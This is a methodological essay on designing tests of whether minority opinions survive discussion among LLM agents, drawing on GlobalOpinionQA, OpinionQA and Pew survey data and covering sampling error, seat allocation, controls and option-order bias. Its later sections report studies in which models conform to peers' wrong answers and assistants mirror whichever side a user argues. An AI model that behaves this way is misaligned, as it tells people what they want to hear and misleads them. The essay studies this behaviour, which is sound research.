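Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that averaging "elides the fact that there is significant variability in opinions within a country". They call averaging a simplifying assumption, and say in their limitations section that it is unclear what to do when people within a country dissent. The assumption is reasonable for comparing a model with whole countries, but a test of whether minority stances survive deliberation is about the dissenters, whom a country average does not identify.

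A test maker can still treat whole countries as groups and look for those that disagree with the rest. During the Iraq war, Pew asked people in 47 countries and territories whether the United States should keep its troops there until the situation had stabilised or remove them as soon as possible. According to the published data file, *llm global opinions*, removal was the most common answer in 43 of them. Keeping the troops led only in Israel (63%), Kenya (61%), Ghana (55%) and Nigeria (51%). An Israeli agent arguing for keeping the troops would represent a national majority, but the discussion would not represent the 37% of Israelis who disagreed.

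The other option is to give an agent both a nationality and the minority stance, such as an American who puts the economy first. The country distribution shows that many such people exist, but nationality is a poor guide to the rest of the persona. For example, when Durmus and colleagues had their model answer as a Russian, its answers condemned sex between unmarried adults far more often than Russians' own answers do.

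An agent given no nationality isn't neutral either. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared base models with post-trained ones. The base version of Llama, Meta's open model, agreed with Nigerian opinion 2.5 percentage points more than with American opinion, but the chat version agreed with American opinion 3.5 points more. Those models are old, but the result is a reason to measure each agent's starting position rather than assume it has none.

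### Which countries can discuss the same question

A discussion between agents representing different countries needs a question that all those countries answered, and GlobalOpinionQA has few of them. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* picked the country with the most answers in each of seven regions: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. Only 245 questions, fewer than one in ten, had answers from all seven. Since 353 questions come from the World Values Survey, at least 108 of those must lack answers from one or more of these countries.

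The bank also probably covers fewer than the 138 countries that *Group Preference Optimization* counts. The file stores samples rather than countries, and a country can have several. For example, a question on air pollution has two entries for China and two for India.

Coverage is uneven in a sample of eighteen questions from the published file, all from Pew. The sample is too small to give reliable proportions for the whole bank.

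| Samples with answers | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 4 to 10 | 7 |
| 19 to 47 | 5 |

Most of the single-country questions would make little sense elsewhere. One asks Swedes about their Moderate Party, and another asks Mexicans which of three parties would deal better with corruption. Questions with four to ten samples often concern one region. For example, 86% of Greeks thought Germany had too much influence in the European Union, while 82% of Swedes thought it had about the right amount. This question would make a good debate, but only between Europeans, because Pew's answers to it come from eight European countries.

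India has answers to eight of the 18 questions in this sample. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Russia each have seven, while Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Jordan and Turkey each have four. The clearest gap is in Africa, where no country has more than four.

Even countries that appear often may not appear in the same questions. A test maker who wants agents from the United States, Germany, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria could use only two of the 18 questions, one about Iraq and one about the effect of global connections on working conditions. In both, the entries for China, India, Brazil and Nigeria are labeled "non-national sample", so each of those four agents would represent only part of its country, and the file doesn't include information about which part.

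People in different countries can also answer the same question about different things. In response to a question about air pollution in "our country", 90% of Colombians and 28% of Poles called it a very big problem, but each group was judging its own country's air. A Colombian and a Pole who gave different answers could both be right, and a discussion would give neither a reason to change their answer. Likewise, a question on whether "your country" was right to use force in Iraq asks Australians and Poles to judge different governments' decisions. Qian removed questions with an unstated national context before running debates, which is sensible for any debate that includes several countries.

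### Errors and missing dates

Some entries contain answers to the wrong question. One question asks whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, or whether it creates hatred that leads to more terrorism. The file gives figures for 19 countries, but only those for China, Greece, Hungary, India and Poland answer that question. The American figures answer a question about whether working with other countries can solve the nation's problems. The figures for the other 13 countries combine answers to two more questions, one about coronavirus and one about compromise in international affairs. All these questions probably begin with the same sentence, which would explain why the compilers merged them. One of the seven appearances counted above for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain is therefore an error.

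Another entry records a Pew question that asked people in seven Asian countries whether being tough with China over territorial disputes mattered more than strong economic ties. The file stores the Philippines' answers under slightly different wording from the other countries', so a similarity score would show no overlap between the Philippines and Malaysia, even though 67% of Filipinos and 92% of Malaysians chose economic ties. A test maker can catch both kinds of error by checking that every option with a share above zero belongs to the question, and then merging duplicates.

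Some questions also keep "don't know" as an option, while others drop it, which makes the remaining answers look more popular. On Pew's question about whether China would replace the United States as the leading superpower, the file shows 49% of the Chinese sample answering that it would not. The file's decimals are consistent with whole percentages that add up to 70 and were rescaled to 100, so about 30% of the sample probably gave no answer and the true share was nearer 34%.

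The file has no dates, so it is harder to judge how old a stance is. The working-conditions question has answers from 44 countries, all listed at the front of Pew Research Center's *Views of a Changing World* (2003), so people probably answered it more than 20 years ago. One question can also combine answers from different periods. The air pollution entry, for example, includes both an "old" and a "current" national sample for India. Two countries may therefore appear to disagree partly because they were surveyed in different years.

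### Returning to the original survey files

Pew and the World Values Survey both release respondent-level data, so a test maker can use GlobalOpinionQA to find a promising question and then return to the source for the individual responses. This recovers the survey year, the sample size and the respondents' recorded traits, and avoids errors that arose when the compilers merged questions. Researchers can also rebuild the bank's format from the source data, as *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) did with the first 259 questions of the World Values Survey and 65 countries.

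The survey's own questionnaires also offer translations and earlier waves. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used these questionnaires. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions and has more than 50 translations, because the survey provides one for every language spoken as a first language by at least 15% of a country's population. The study kept 144 questions after removing those that were factual or about personal experience. It found 75 opinion questions that appear in all of the last three waves, which a test maker could use to check whether a minority is growing or shrinking before choosing it.

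The official translations may also make national agents more accurate. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues used the official wording and tested ten countries. Switching to the local language brought the models' answers closer to the country's in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average alignment score was 0.812 with a plain English question, 0.836 when the models pretended to be Chinese, and 0.859 when they also received the question in Chinese. The two studies differ in their models and in how they obtained answers, so the better translations may not explain the whole difference.

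Liu and colleagues still compare whole countries, and they count every respondent equally. Williams and colleagues apply the survey's weights and divide respondents by sex, age and politics. They define conservatives, for example, as people who place themselves at 8, 9 or 10 on a ten-point left-right scale. Their political groups combine people from all countries, which would not suit a discussion of one nation's politics, but a test maker could select only German conservatives from the same data.

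In a national sample of 1,200, a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 60 members, so the margin of error on an even split is about 13 percentage points before accounting for weighting. A religious minority of that size that appears to favour a policy by 55 to 45 may actually oppose it. Larger groups, such as young or left-wing respondents, are safer sources of a dissenting stance.

The original data also shows which opinions go together. Williams and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of questions was related across their ten groups, then checked whether personas reproduced the pattern. The correlation between the personas' pattern and the human one was 0.158, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between two random halves of the human respondents was 0.999. The study used one small model, Phi-3, so larger models may do better. Even so,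 an agent given one minority opinion and a group label may not express the other opinions that usually accompany it. Giving the agent a real respondent's other answers, as in the OpinionQA method described earlier, would supply some of them.

But the respondent-level data can't correct the choice of questions. Williams and colleagues note that the World Values Survey grew out of a European values project and still carries Western assumptions. The questionnaire may omit a dispute that matters greatly in Nigeria or Myanmar, and then the data will contain no minority stance on it.

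## One Pew question turned into a deliberation test

In February 2021, Pew asked 2,596 Americans about "whether or not to limit Chinese students studying in the U.S." Santurkar and colleagues print the question as their example from that survey, Wave 82. *Most Americans Support Tough Stance Toward China on Human Rights, Economic Issues* (Silver, Devlin and Huang, 2021) gives the answers by age, party and education, so a test maker can turn the question into a scored test almost entirely with published figures.

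| Strongly support limits | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 34% | 25% | 18% | 2% |

### Finding a group that disagrees

The test maker first has to decide whether to treat the four options as four stances or two. If each option counts as a stance, "somewhat support" is the most common, and even strong supporters are a minority. Two stances suit a deliberation better because the dispute is over whether to have limits at all, and Pew also merges the options this way in its subgroup figures. With two stances, support leads by 55% to 43%, so opposition is the minority stance in the population.

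| Group | Oppose limits | Support limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| Aged 30–49 | 49% | 49% |
| Aged 50–64 | 31% | 69% |
| Aged 65 and over | 29% | 69% |
| College graduates | 52% | 47% |
| No college degree | 39% | 59% |
| Democrats and leaners | 56% | 42% |
| Republicans and leaners | 29% | 69% |

Adults under 30, Democrats and college graduates all lean towards opposition, adults under 30 most clearly. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as part of that party, whereas OpinionQA's party trait keeps independents separate, so recalculating the Democratic figure from OpinionQA will give a somewhat different number.

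Roughly three in ten opponents are Republicans or Republican leaners, and a test that gives every opponent a Democratic persona leaves them out. Democrats and leaners were 49% of the weighted sample and 56% of them were opposed, so they account for about 27 of the 43 percentage points of overall opposition. Republicans and leaners were 44% of the sample and account for about 13 points.

These opinions date from 2021. Pew Research Center asked 4,351 people the same question in its September 2025 survey, which is a better source for a test of current opinion.

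### Checking the gap against sampling error

A subgroup can seem to disagree with the population merely because of the people Pew happened to reach. For a share p among n respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × design effect / n).

The polling firm Langer Research defines the design effect as how much a survey's sampling variability differs from that of a simple random sample, for example because of weighting. With a design effect of 2, a survey of 1,000 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 500.

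Silver and colleagues report a margin of error of 2.7 points for the whole sample, 3.9 for the 1,106 Republicans and leaners, and 3.7 for the 1,410 Democrats and leaners. Solving the margin-of-error formula for the design effect, with p at 0.5, gives about 1.97 for the whole sample, 1.75 for the Republican group and 2.01 for the Democratic group. The Democrats' 56% is more than 3.7 points above half, so they pass the test for a dissenting subgroup.

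Pew's report doesn't give the sample size for adults under 30, but Pew supplies such figures on request, and anyone with the respondent-level data can count the respondents. If there were 350 and the design effect were 1.7 (both numbers are illustrative), the margin of error would be 6.8 points at p = 0.5 and 6.5 points at the observed 66%, which would put opposition between about 59% and 73%. A majority of young adults would still oppose limits even with 70 respondents and a design effect of 2, which would make the margin just under 16 points.

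College graduates don't pass. About 52.5% of those who answered opposed limits, which is only 2.5 points above half. With the same illustrative design effect, the wave would have needed just over 2,600 graduates to bring the margin of error below 2.5 points, but it had only 2,596 respondents in total.

The margin of error is much larger for small religious groups. For an illustrative group of 25 people, it is about 20 points at p = 0.5 without a design effect and about 26 points with a design effect of 1.7. At least 18 of the 25 would have to choose the same side for the lead to exceed the margin, or 19 with the design effect. The formula also becomes unreliable at this size. If all 25 gave the same answer, it would give a margin of zero, even though 25 people can't establish that a whole religious community is unanimous.

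Searching through many groups requires a stricter standard than making a single comparison. Even if none of OpinionQA's 60 groups truly differed from the population on a question, about three would appear to differ at the 95% level. It is safer to choose the group before looking at the answers, or to confirm the difference in another survey.

### Filling five seats

The test maker now has to decide how many opponents and supporters each group of agents will contain. If each of five seats goes to a random draw from a population in which a share p holds the minority stance, the chance of getting exactly k dissenters is

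P(k) = C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of five. The table applies this to an illustrative minority of 20% and to the opponents of limits, who are 44% of the people who answered.

| Dissenters among five agents | Minority of 20% | Minority of 44% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 6% |
| One | 41% | 22% |
| Two | 20% | 34% |
| Three or more | 6% | 39% |

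With a 20% minority, a third of the groups contain no minority members, so they can't show whether the minority stance survives deliberation. With a 44% minority, minority members outnumber the other side in 39% of groups. Random seating is the right choice for estimating how often a small group drawn by lot would hear the minority at all, but it is wasteful for studying what happens to a lone dissenter. Even with the 20% minority, the test maker would have to run nearly 1,000 groups to get 400 with exactly one dissenter.

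Proportional seating gives each stance its share of the seats. A 20% minority gets one seat in every group, so no group lacks a minority member. Opponents of limits are due 2.2 seats, so they get either two in every group or two in most groups and three in the rest, but a group with three opponents no longer tests a minority stance. Very small populations get no seat. Muslims were about 0.7% of this wave, so a proportional panel would need about 143 seats to include one.

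With deliberately balanced seating, the test maker ignores the population shares and runs the same number of groups with one, two, three and four opponents, so each stance is outnumbered equally often and by the same margins. For example, one set of groups has a lone opponent and four supporters, and another has the reverse. If opponents give way when outnumbered and supporters don't, the number of seats each side holds can't be the only cause. To estimate results for randomly drawn groups, the test maker can weight the result for each split by its probability in the table.

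The number of allies matters a great deal, at least on factual questions. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 250 cases in which GPT-4o had chosen a wrong answer and gave it invented answers from four peers. When one peer had the correct answer and the other three shared the same wrong one, GPT-4o ended with the correct answer in 14.0% of cases. This rose to 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three. A test that mixes groups with one dissenter and groups with two would average away this 47-point difference.

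Dissenters in their ordinary groups of five show a similar pattern. Among agents that had the right answer and kept it when asked again alone, 68.4% switched to a peer's wrong answer if none of the four peers agreed with them. With one ally the share fell to 41.6%, and with three it was 6.3%. Agents without allies may also have faced harder questions, so peer pressure may not explain all of this difference. Assigned seats avoid that problem because the test maker decides which agent has no allies, regardless of how hard the question is.

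### Giving an agent the stance

The test maker can tell an agent which group it belongs to, which answer it chose, or what it thinks and why. The entries in the table are illustrative.

| Form | Instruction for an opponent of limits | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | You are an American under 30. | The stance and the reasons |
| Ticked answer | You somewhat oppose limiting Chinese students. | The reasons |
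| Written stance | You somewhat oppose limits. These students' fees help to pay for courses, and a cap would punish them for their government's actions. You would accept checks on students in military research. | Replies to objections |

Giving agents a group label leaves the split of opinions to chance. If five agents with the label "under 30" reproduced their group's real distribution, one or two of them would support limits. But earlier experiments with personas showed that agents often misjudge their group's opinions, so the test maker has to ask for private answers before the deliberation and discard groups with the wrong split. A label is still the right choice if the test is meant to measure how well a persona agent represents young Americans.

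A survey answer determines which side an agent takes and can also indicate whether it holds that view "somewhat" or "strongly". Both sides should hold their views with the same intensity, because four strong supporters facing one mild opponent would test the effect of intensity as well as numbers. But the model still has to generate the reasons for each view, and several agents built from one model may give the same ones.

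A written stance gives the test maker the most control, but the survey has little material for writing one, because Pew didn't ask why people supported or opposed limits on Chinese students. Pew did ask in the same survey what came to mind when people thought about China, and its staff sorted 2,010 of the replies by theme, but most are about the country rather than its students. One 79-year-old man complained about reliance on Chinese goods and added that Chinese people "are welcomed here as students".

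Answers to the neighbouring questions rule out some caricatures. Since 80% of Americans welcomed international students in general and 55% supported limits on Chinese students, at least 35% must have held both views. A written stance that made every supporter of the limits hostile to foreign students would therefore misrepresent most of them. The published figures suggest that an opponent under 30 would regard China as a competitor (63% of the age group) rather than an enemy (20%). They don't show whether the same people opposed the limits and called China a competitor, but the respondent-level data would.

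The test maker can compare the three forms by running the same groups with each one, keeping the seats and discussion rules the same. If opposition survives as a written stance but not as a ticked answer, the lack of reasons probably contributed to its loss.

Both sides' answers should take the same form, because reasons can make an answer more persuasive even when they are bad. Hao and colleagues gave three models a wrong answer from one invented peer and varied the text that came with it. They chose 500 cases where GPT-4o seemed likely to give way, so models would give way less often in ordinary debates.

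| Text from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with an argument about the question itself. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. The longer texts may have had some effect through their length alone, so the written stances should be about equally long on both sides. Qian checks for an effect of length by replacing an agent's real argument with filler of the same length.

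### Asking again without discussion

Some agents would change their answers if someone simply repeated the question, so the test needs a control like Flechtner's runs without discussion. In the control, each agent starts from the same first answer it has in the discussion run and answers again without seeing anything from the others.

Hao and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects such as law and physics. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete data, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again from the same starting point under three separate conditions.

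| What the agent saw before answering again | Changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | 36.98% |
| Its peers' answers | 46.85% |
| Its peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

Without the control, a researcher might attribute the whole 46.85% to the peers' answers. Subtracting the control rate leaves about 10 points, but this net difference hides changes in both directions. Of the 2,436 agents that changed after seeing their peers' answers, 1,342 also changed in the control. The other 1,094 changed only after seeing the answers, while a separate 581 changed only in the control. The test maker should therefore compare each agent's behavior across conditions as well as the overall rates.

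For this comparison, Hao and colleagues use a narrower measure they call strict conformity. They start with the 3,277 agents that kept their answer in the control and count those that switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. There were 960, or 29.3%.

The size of the effect varies so much between models that a test maker can't use a rate from another study. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers on disputed MMLU-Pro questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.83% after seeing its peers' answers, so for that model, seeing them was associated with fewer changes. A before-and-after test without a control would have suggested that seeing them led to more changes.

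The wording of the second request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On another set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If the discussion ends with a request to reconsider, the control has to use the same words. The options should also appear in the same order in both, and reversing that order in half of the runs would show whether "strongly support" is chosen more often when it comes first.

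All of these questions had correct answers, and the agents chose their own starting positions. An agent with a written stance on Chinese students may be much steadier, in which case the control will show few changes, but the test maker has to run it to find out. Qian avoids repeating the question by recording the position each agent gives along with its reply, but an agent's position in a reply to the group may differ from its private answer.

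One repetition per agent is still a weak baseline, because an agent that keeps its stance once might abandon it the next time. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model many times alone and many times after it has seen other participants' answers, then compares the two distributions. It also separates answers the model sometimes gives alone from those it never gives alone. If an agent that opposes limits switches to support after seeing the group's answers, and it sometimes chose support alone, the group may have settled an existing uncertainty. If it never chose support alone, the switch is closer to conformity in the ordinary sense.

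A further control could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of other agents' presence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) cites evidence that repeating a claim can change which of two conflicting claims a model prefers. Four supporters will often repeat one another, so a test maker could show the lone opponent the same text as unsigned notes. If the opponent changes its answer just as often, the presence of other agents isn't the cause.

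### Scoring the runs

The retention rate is the share of agents whose private answer is the same before and after the discussion. For this question, the test maker should report it for both the exact option and the side (support or oppose). An agent that moves from "somewhat oppose" to "strongly oppose" has changed its option but kept its side, while an agent that moves the same distance to "somewhat support" has abandoned the minority stance.

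The illustrative results below come from 100 groups with a lone opponent and 100 with a lone supporter. Each figure is the number of dissenters who kept their original position.

| Lone dissenter | Asked again alone | After discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of limits | 94 of 100 | 84 of 100 | −10 points |
| Supporter of limits | 82 of 100 | 52 of 100 | −30 points |

If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the margins of error are about 9 points for the opponents' loss and 12 for the supporters'. Discussion therefore weakens both kinds of dissent, but it weakens the supporters' more. The 20-point difference, with a margin of about 15, can't come from being outnumbered, because both faced four agents on the other side. The model may lean towards opposition, or the opponents' written reasons may be better. A test with only lone opponents would have missed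 this difference and made minority stances appear to survive fairly well.

The group answer needs the same control, because a close vote can change by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 10% chance of switching sides whenever it answers again. Without any discussion, a group that starts with four supporters and one opponent will then have a majority opposed about 5% of the time. For a group that starts with three supporters and two opponents, this happens about 22% of the time. The test maker should therefore compare the votes after discussion with votes counted from the control answers.

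Individual changes can also cancel out in the vote. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, when agents read their peers' reasoning, 107 group answers that were wrong in the control became right, and another 107 went from right to wrong. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that began two against one and became unanimous ended on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of questions, depending on the model. A unanimous verdict on Chinese students would therefore often be the answer most agents started with.

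Scoring the reported reasons requires a list of the points made before the discussion. The illustrative written stance above contains three: the students' fees, punishment for a government's actions, and checks on military research. A reader or another model can count how many of these appear in the group's final statement. For the control, the test maker has the same summariser write a statement from the five agents' separate replies. If, for example, the control statements contain 2.4 of the three points on average and the statements after discussion contain 1.5, then 0.6 points are lost in the summary and a further 0.9 in the discussion.

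Asking agents why they changed sides is a poor substitute. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* asked models that had gone along with a group why they did so. Qwen2-72B tended to deny that the group had influenced it, while another model was more willing to admit it. A test that relied on such explanations would partly measure how willing each model is to admit to conforming.

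## What multiple-choice answers leave out

A multiple-choice answer records which of the listed options came closest to a person's view on the day of the survey. An agent that has to argue for that view also needs reasons for it, conditions under which it would accept the other side's proposal, and some idea of how much the issue matters to the people it represents and what would change their minds.

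### One answer, opposed reasons

One OpinionQA question asks people how confident they are that the international community's actions will significantly reduce the effects of climate change. Two people could both tick "not at all confident" for opposite reasons. One thinks governments have promised far too little and wants binding cuts in emissions. The other thinks human activity barely affects the climate and wants to scrap the cuts already agreed. The survey file records the same answer for both, but they would argue against each other in a discussion of climate policy.

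If a test maker assigns an agent only the answer "not at all confident", the model has to choose which of these two people's arguments to use. The agent could start with the first person's argument and finish with the second's, and the retention rate would still count its stance as unchanged.

Pew sometimes asks for reasons in follow-up questions that remind respondents of their previous answer and continue "Is this because". Santurkar and colleagues dropped these questions, so a test maker who finds a promising question in the bank should check Pew's original questionnaire for a follow-up.

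The conditions attached to a stance can matter as much as the reasons for it. Pew Research Center's methods guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes two cases in which a small change to a question reversed the result.

| Question | Leading answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule (2003) | Favour, 68% | Oppose, 25% |
| The same, even if US forces might suffer thousands of casualties | Oppose, 48% | Favour, 43% |
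| Should President Bush focus on domestic or foreign policy? (2002) | Domestic policy, 52% | Foreign policy, 34% |
| The same, with "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy" | War on terrorism, 52% | Domestic policy, 33% |

Opposition to the Iraq war was a minority stance when the survey question didn't mention casualties, but the most common answer when it did. If the people who heard the two versions were otherwise alike, at least about a quarter of the public supported military action but not if it meant casualties. An instruction to favour military action doesn't specify whether the agent represents one of these people. If the agent changes its position after another agent mentions casualties, the test maker can't tell whether it gave in to pressure or responded as many real supporters would have.

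### Positions missing from the list

Pew often chooses its answer options by first asking an open-ended question and then listing the most common replies. It also recommends at most four or five options for opinion questions, because people struggle to keep more in mind. Both practices suit a survey of the whole public, but they can exclude a rare position before anyone has measured it.

After the 2008 presidential election, Pew tested how much a list of options affects survey answers. It asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some heard five options and could name another issue, while others answered in their own words.

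| Most important issue | Five options offered | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue outside the five | 8% | 43% |

When people chose from a list of issues, a majority picked the economy, compared with about a third when there was no list. Most people whose main issue wasn't on the list picked a listed one, even though they were free to name their own. In OpinionQA, the only alternative to the listed answers is to refuse, which people did about 1.5% of the time. Most people whose view was missing must therefore have ticked an answer close to it. For example, someone who wants to keep Chinese students out of military research only could reasonably tick either "somewhat support" or "somewhat oppose" on the question about limiting Chinese students.

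The bank can't supply a stance that its multiple-choice answers leave out, because it has no wording for the stance and no data on how many people hold it or who they are. A test maker who wants to use such a stance needs evidence from elsewhere that people hold it, such as data sets in which people explain their views in writing.

Some of the support for a listed answer can come from the form of the question. When a survey asks whether people agree with a statement, less educated and less informed respondents are more likely than others to say they do, which pollsters call acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center asked one of its questions about values in two forms, as a statement to agree or disagree with and as a choice between two opposing statements. The overall results and the pattern of answers across education levels were both very different between the two forms.

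Many GlobalOpinionQA questions could suffer from this bias toward agreeing, such as whether people agree that men make better business executives than women. Pew adds that the bias is stronger when an interviewer is present, as in the World Values Survey. If the original files show that people with little schooling dissent on an agree-or-disagree question, the test maker should look for a survey that offers both positions before treating the dissent as genuine.

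### "Don't know", refusals and middle answers

Few people refuse to answer, so leaving refusals out of OpinionQA's distributions usually changes the figures very little. GlobalOpinionQA keeps "don't know" for some questions and not for others, and Durmus and colleagues print one example with the option "DK/Refused". This option combines people who have no opinion with people who won't reveal theirs. Some of the second group may be hiding the views that a test of minority survival needs.

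Dropping "don't know" can both create a minority camp and remove one, as these invented figures show.

| | Support | Oppose | Don't know | Support to oppose without "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 45% | 35% | 20% | 56 to 44 |
| Young adults | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40 to 60 |

In the full figures, half of the young adults have no opinion and only 30% oppose the policy. Dropping the "don't know" answers makes it appear that a clear majority of them oppose it. An agent that represented them on that basis would defend a firm position, whereas the typical young adult would have had questions for both sides. The test also leaves out the fifth of the whole population that is undecided.

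The share of undecided people also depends on how the pollster reaches them. Over the phone, respondents could volunteer "neither" or "don't know". When Pew moved its American surveys online, results tended to shift more on questions that had drawn such answers. A test maker who compares an interview survey with an online one may therefore find a difference in indecision that comes from the survey method.

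A middle answer such as "depends on the situation" is a conditional stance, not a lack of opinion, and people who choose it could probably explain the conditions. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model in Durmus and colleagues' study assigned this option 67.3% of its probability and "morally unacceptable" only 0.8%. If a test maker dropped the middle option and rescaled the rest, "morally unacceptable" would still have only about 2%, and the results would look like a verdict even though most of the model's original probability was on the conditional answer.

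### Letters, option order and forced answers

Models also respond to features of a questionnaire that have nothing to do with opinion, and researchers documented this soon after the two banks appeared. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They used OpinionQA's style of prompt, in which a letter labels each option, and shuffled the answers among the letters. For a question with k options, they measured a model's preference for the letter A as

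A-bias = P(A) − 1/k,

where P(A) is the average probability of choosing whichever answer carries that letter. With two options, an unbiased model chooses A half of the time. A model that chooses it 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3.

All 43 models substantially favored the answer labeled A, and the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of what it stood for. Depending on the order of the answers to the question about sex, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

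Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders to cancel the bias. The averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options, especially for base models. They concluded that a model seems to represent some groups better than others because those groups' own answers are closer to an even spread. For example, a model that splits 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question gets an OpinionQA alignment score of 0.95 against a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.6 against a group that splits 90 to 10. The model seems to represent the first group better, although its answers contain no information about either.

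Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. both shuffled the answer options as a check, and their main conclusions held. But those conclusions are based on averages over hundreds of questions, and a deliberation test may use only a few. On a single question, a preference for one letter can determine which side an agent starts on. Five copies of a model may therefore all choose A for reasons unrelated to the issue.

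Test makers also cannot rely on the corrections that pollsters use for people. People who fill in a survey themselves tend to favour options near the top of the list, but the models favoured the letter A even when it was not near the top. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) also reversed the options of survey questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite it as further evidence that models' biases are generally unlike people's.

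Researchers also tested early on what models do when they aren't forced to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. Of 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

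Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the same options without telling them to pick one. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never gave a valid answer, and a fourth gave one in 62 attempts. A version of Mistral gave valid answers most often, 75.8% of the time. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95% stressed the model's inability to hold opinions, but 63% presented arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% refused to answer. Most of these replies therefore contained arguments that a deliberation needs, and scoring only the ticked options would have discarded them.

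OpinionQA's method hides how often models avoid taking sides. Santurkar and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the option letters and ignored every other way a reply might begin. The most advanced OpenAI model they tested chose the refusal option about 2% of the time, although OpenAI had trained it with human feedback, which often encourages models to avoid taking sides. Durmus and colleagues went further and began the model's reply for it, with words to the effect that if it had to select an option, its answer would be the letter that followed.

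Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues told two models to choose an answer and asked about each statement in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". The models' answers changed again when the questions were open-ended.

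### What happens when someone argues back

Companies have since replaced most of those models, but newer work still finds that question format affects the results. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. Kabir and colleagues found that, compared with open questions, multiple-choice questions underestimate how well models match the values of different cultures, and that reordering the options made answers unstable. Khan and colleagues also found that results varied with the question format, and that a model's match with a culture on one dimension didn't predict its match on others.

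Nogueira and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a deliberation. They tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion to pension reform. Another model talked to each assistant for five turns, playing a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In half the conversations the user pressed the assistant for its opinion, and in the other half the user argued about the topic without asking for one. A judging model then classified the assistant's final reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

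An assistant mirrored the user on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with the user who supported the claim and with the user who opposed it. The table gives the share of topics on which this happened for five of the assistants.

| Assistant | User asked for its opinion | User argued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
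| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

The median rose by a factor of about 1.6, less than the factor of two to three claimed in the paper's abstract. The increase was still large for most assistants, but not for all of them, so mirroring isn't inevitable.

In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, an assistant's first reply was a poor predictor of its last. The judge gave the same verdict at all five turns in only 31.5% of a sample of 289 conversations. When users stated their own side and kept asking for an opinion, assistants took that side in about 22% of first replies and 71% of fifth replies. Many began by explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. A questionnaire that recorded only this first reply would have classed them as neutral, although the researchers didn't test this with a questionnaire.

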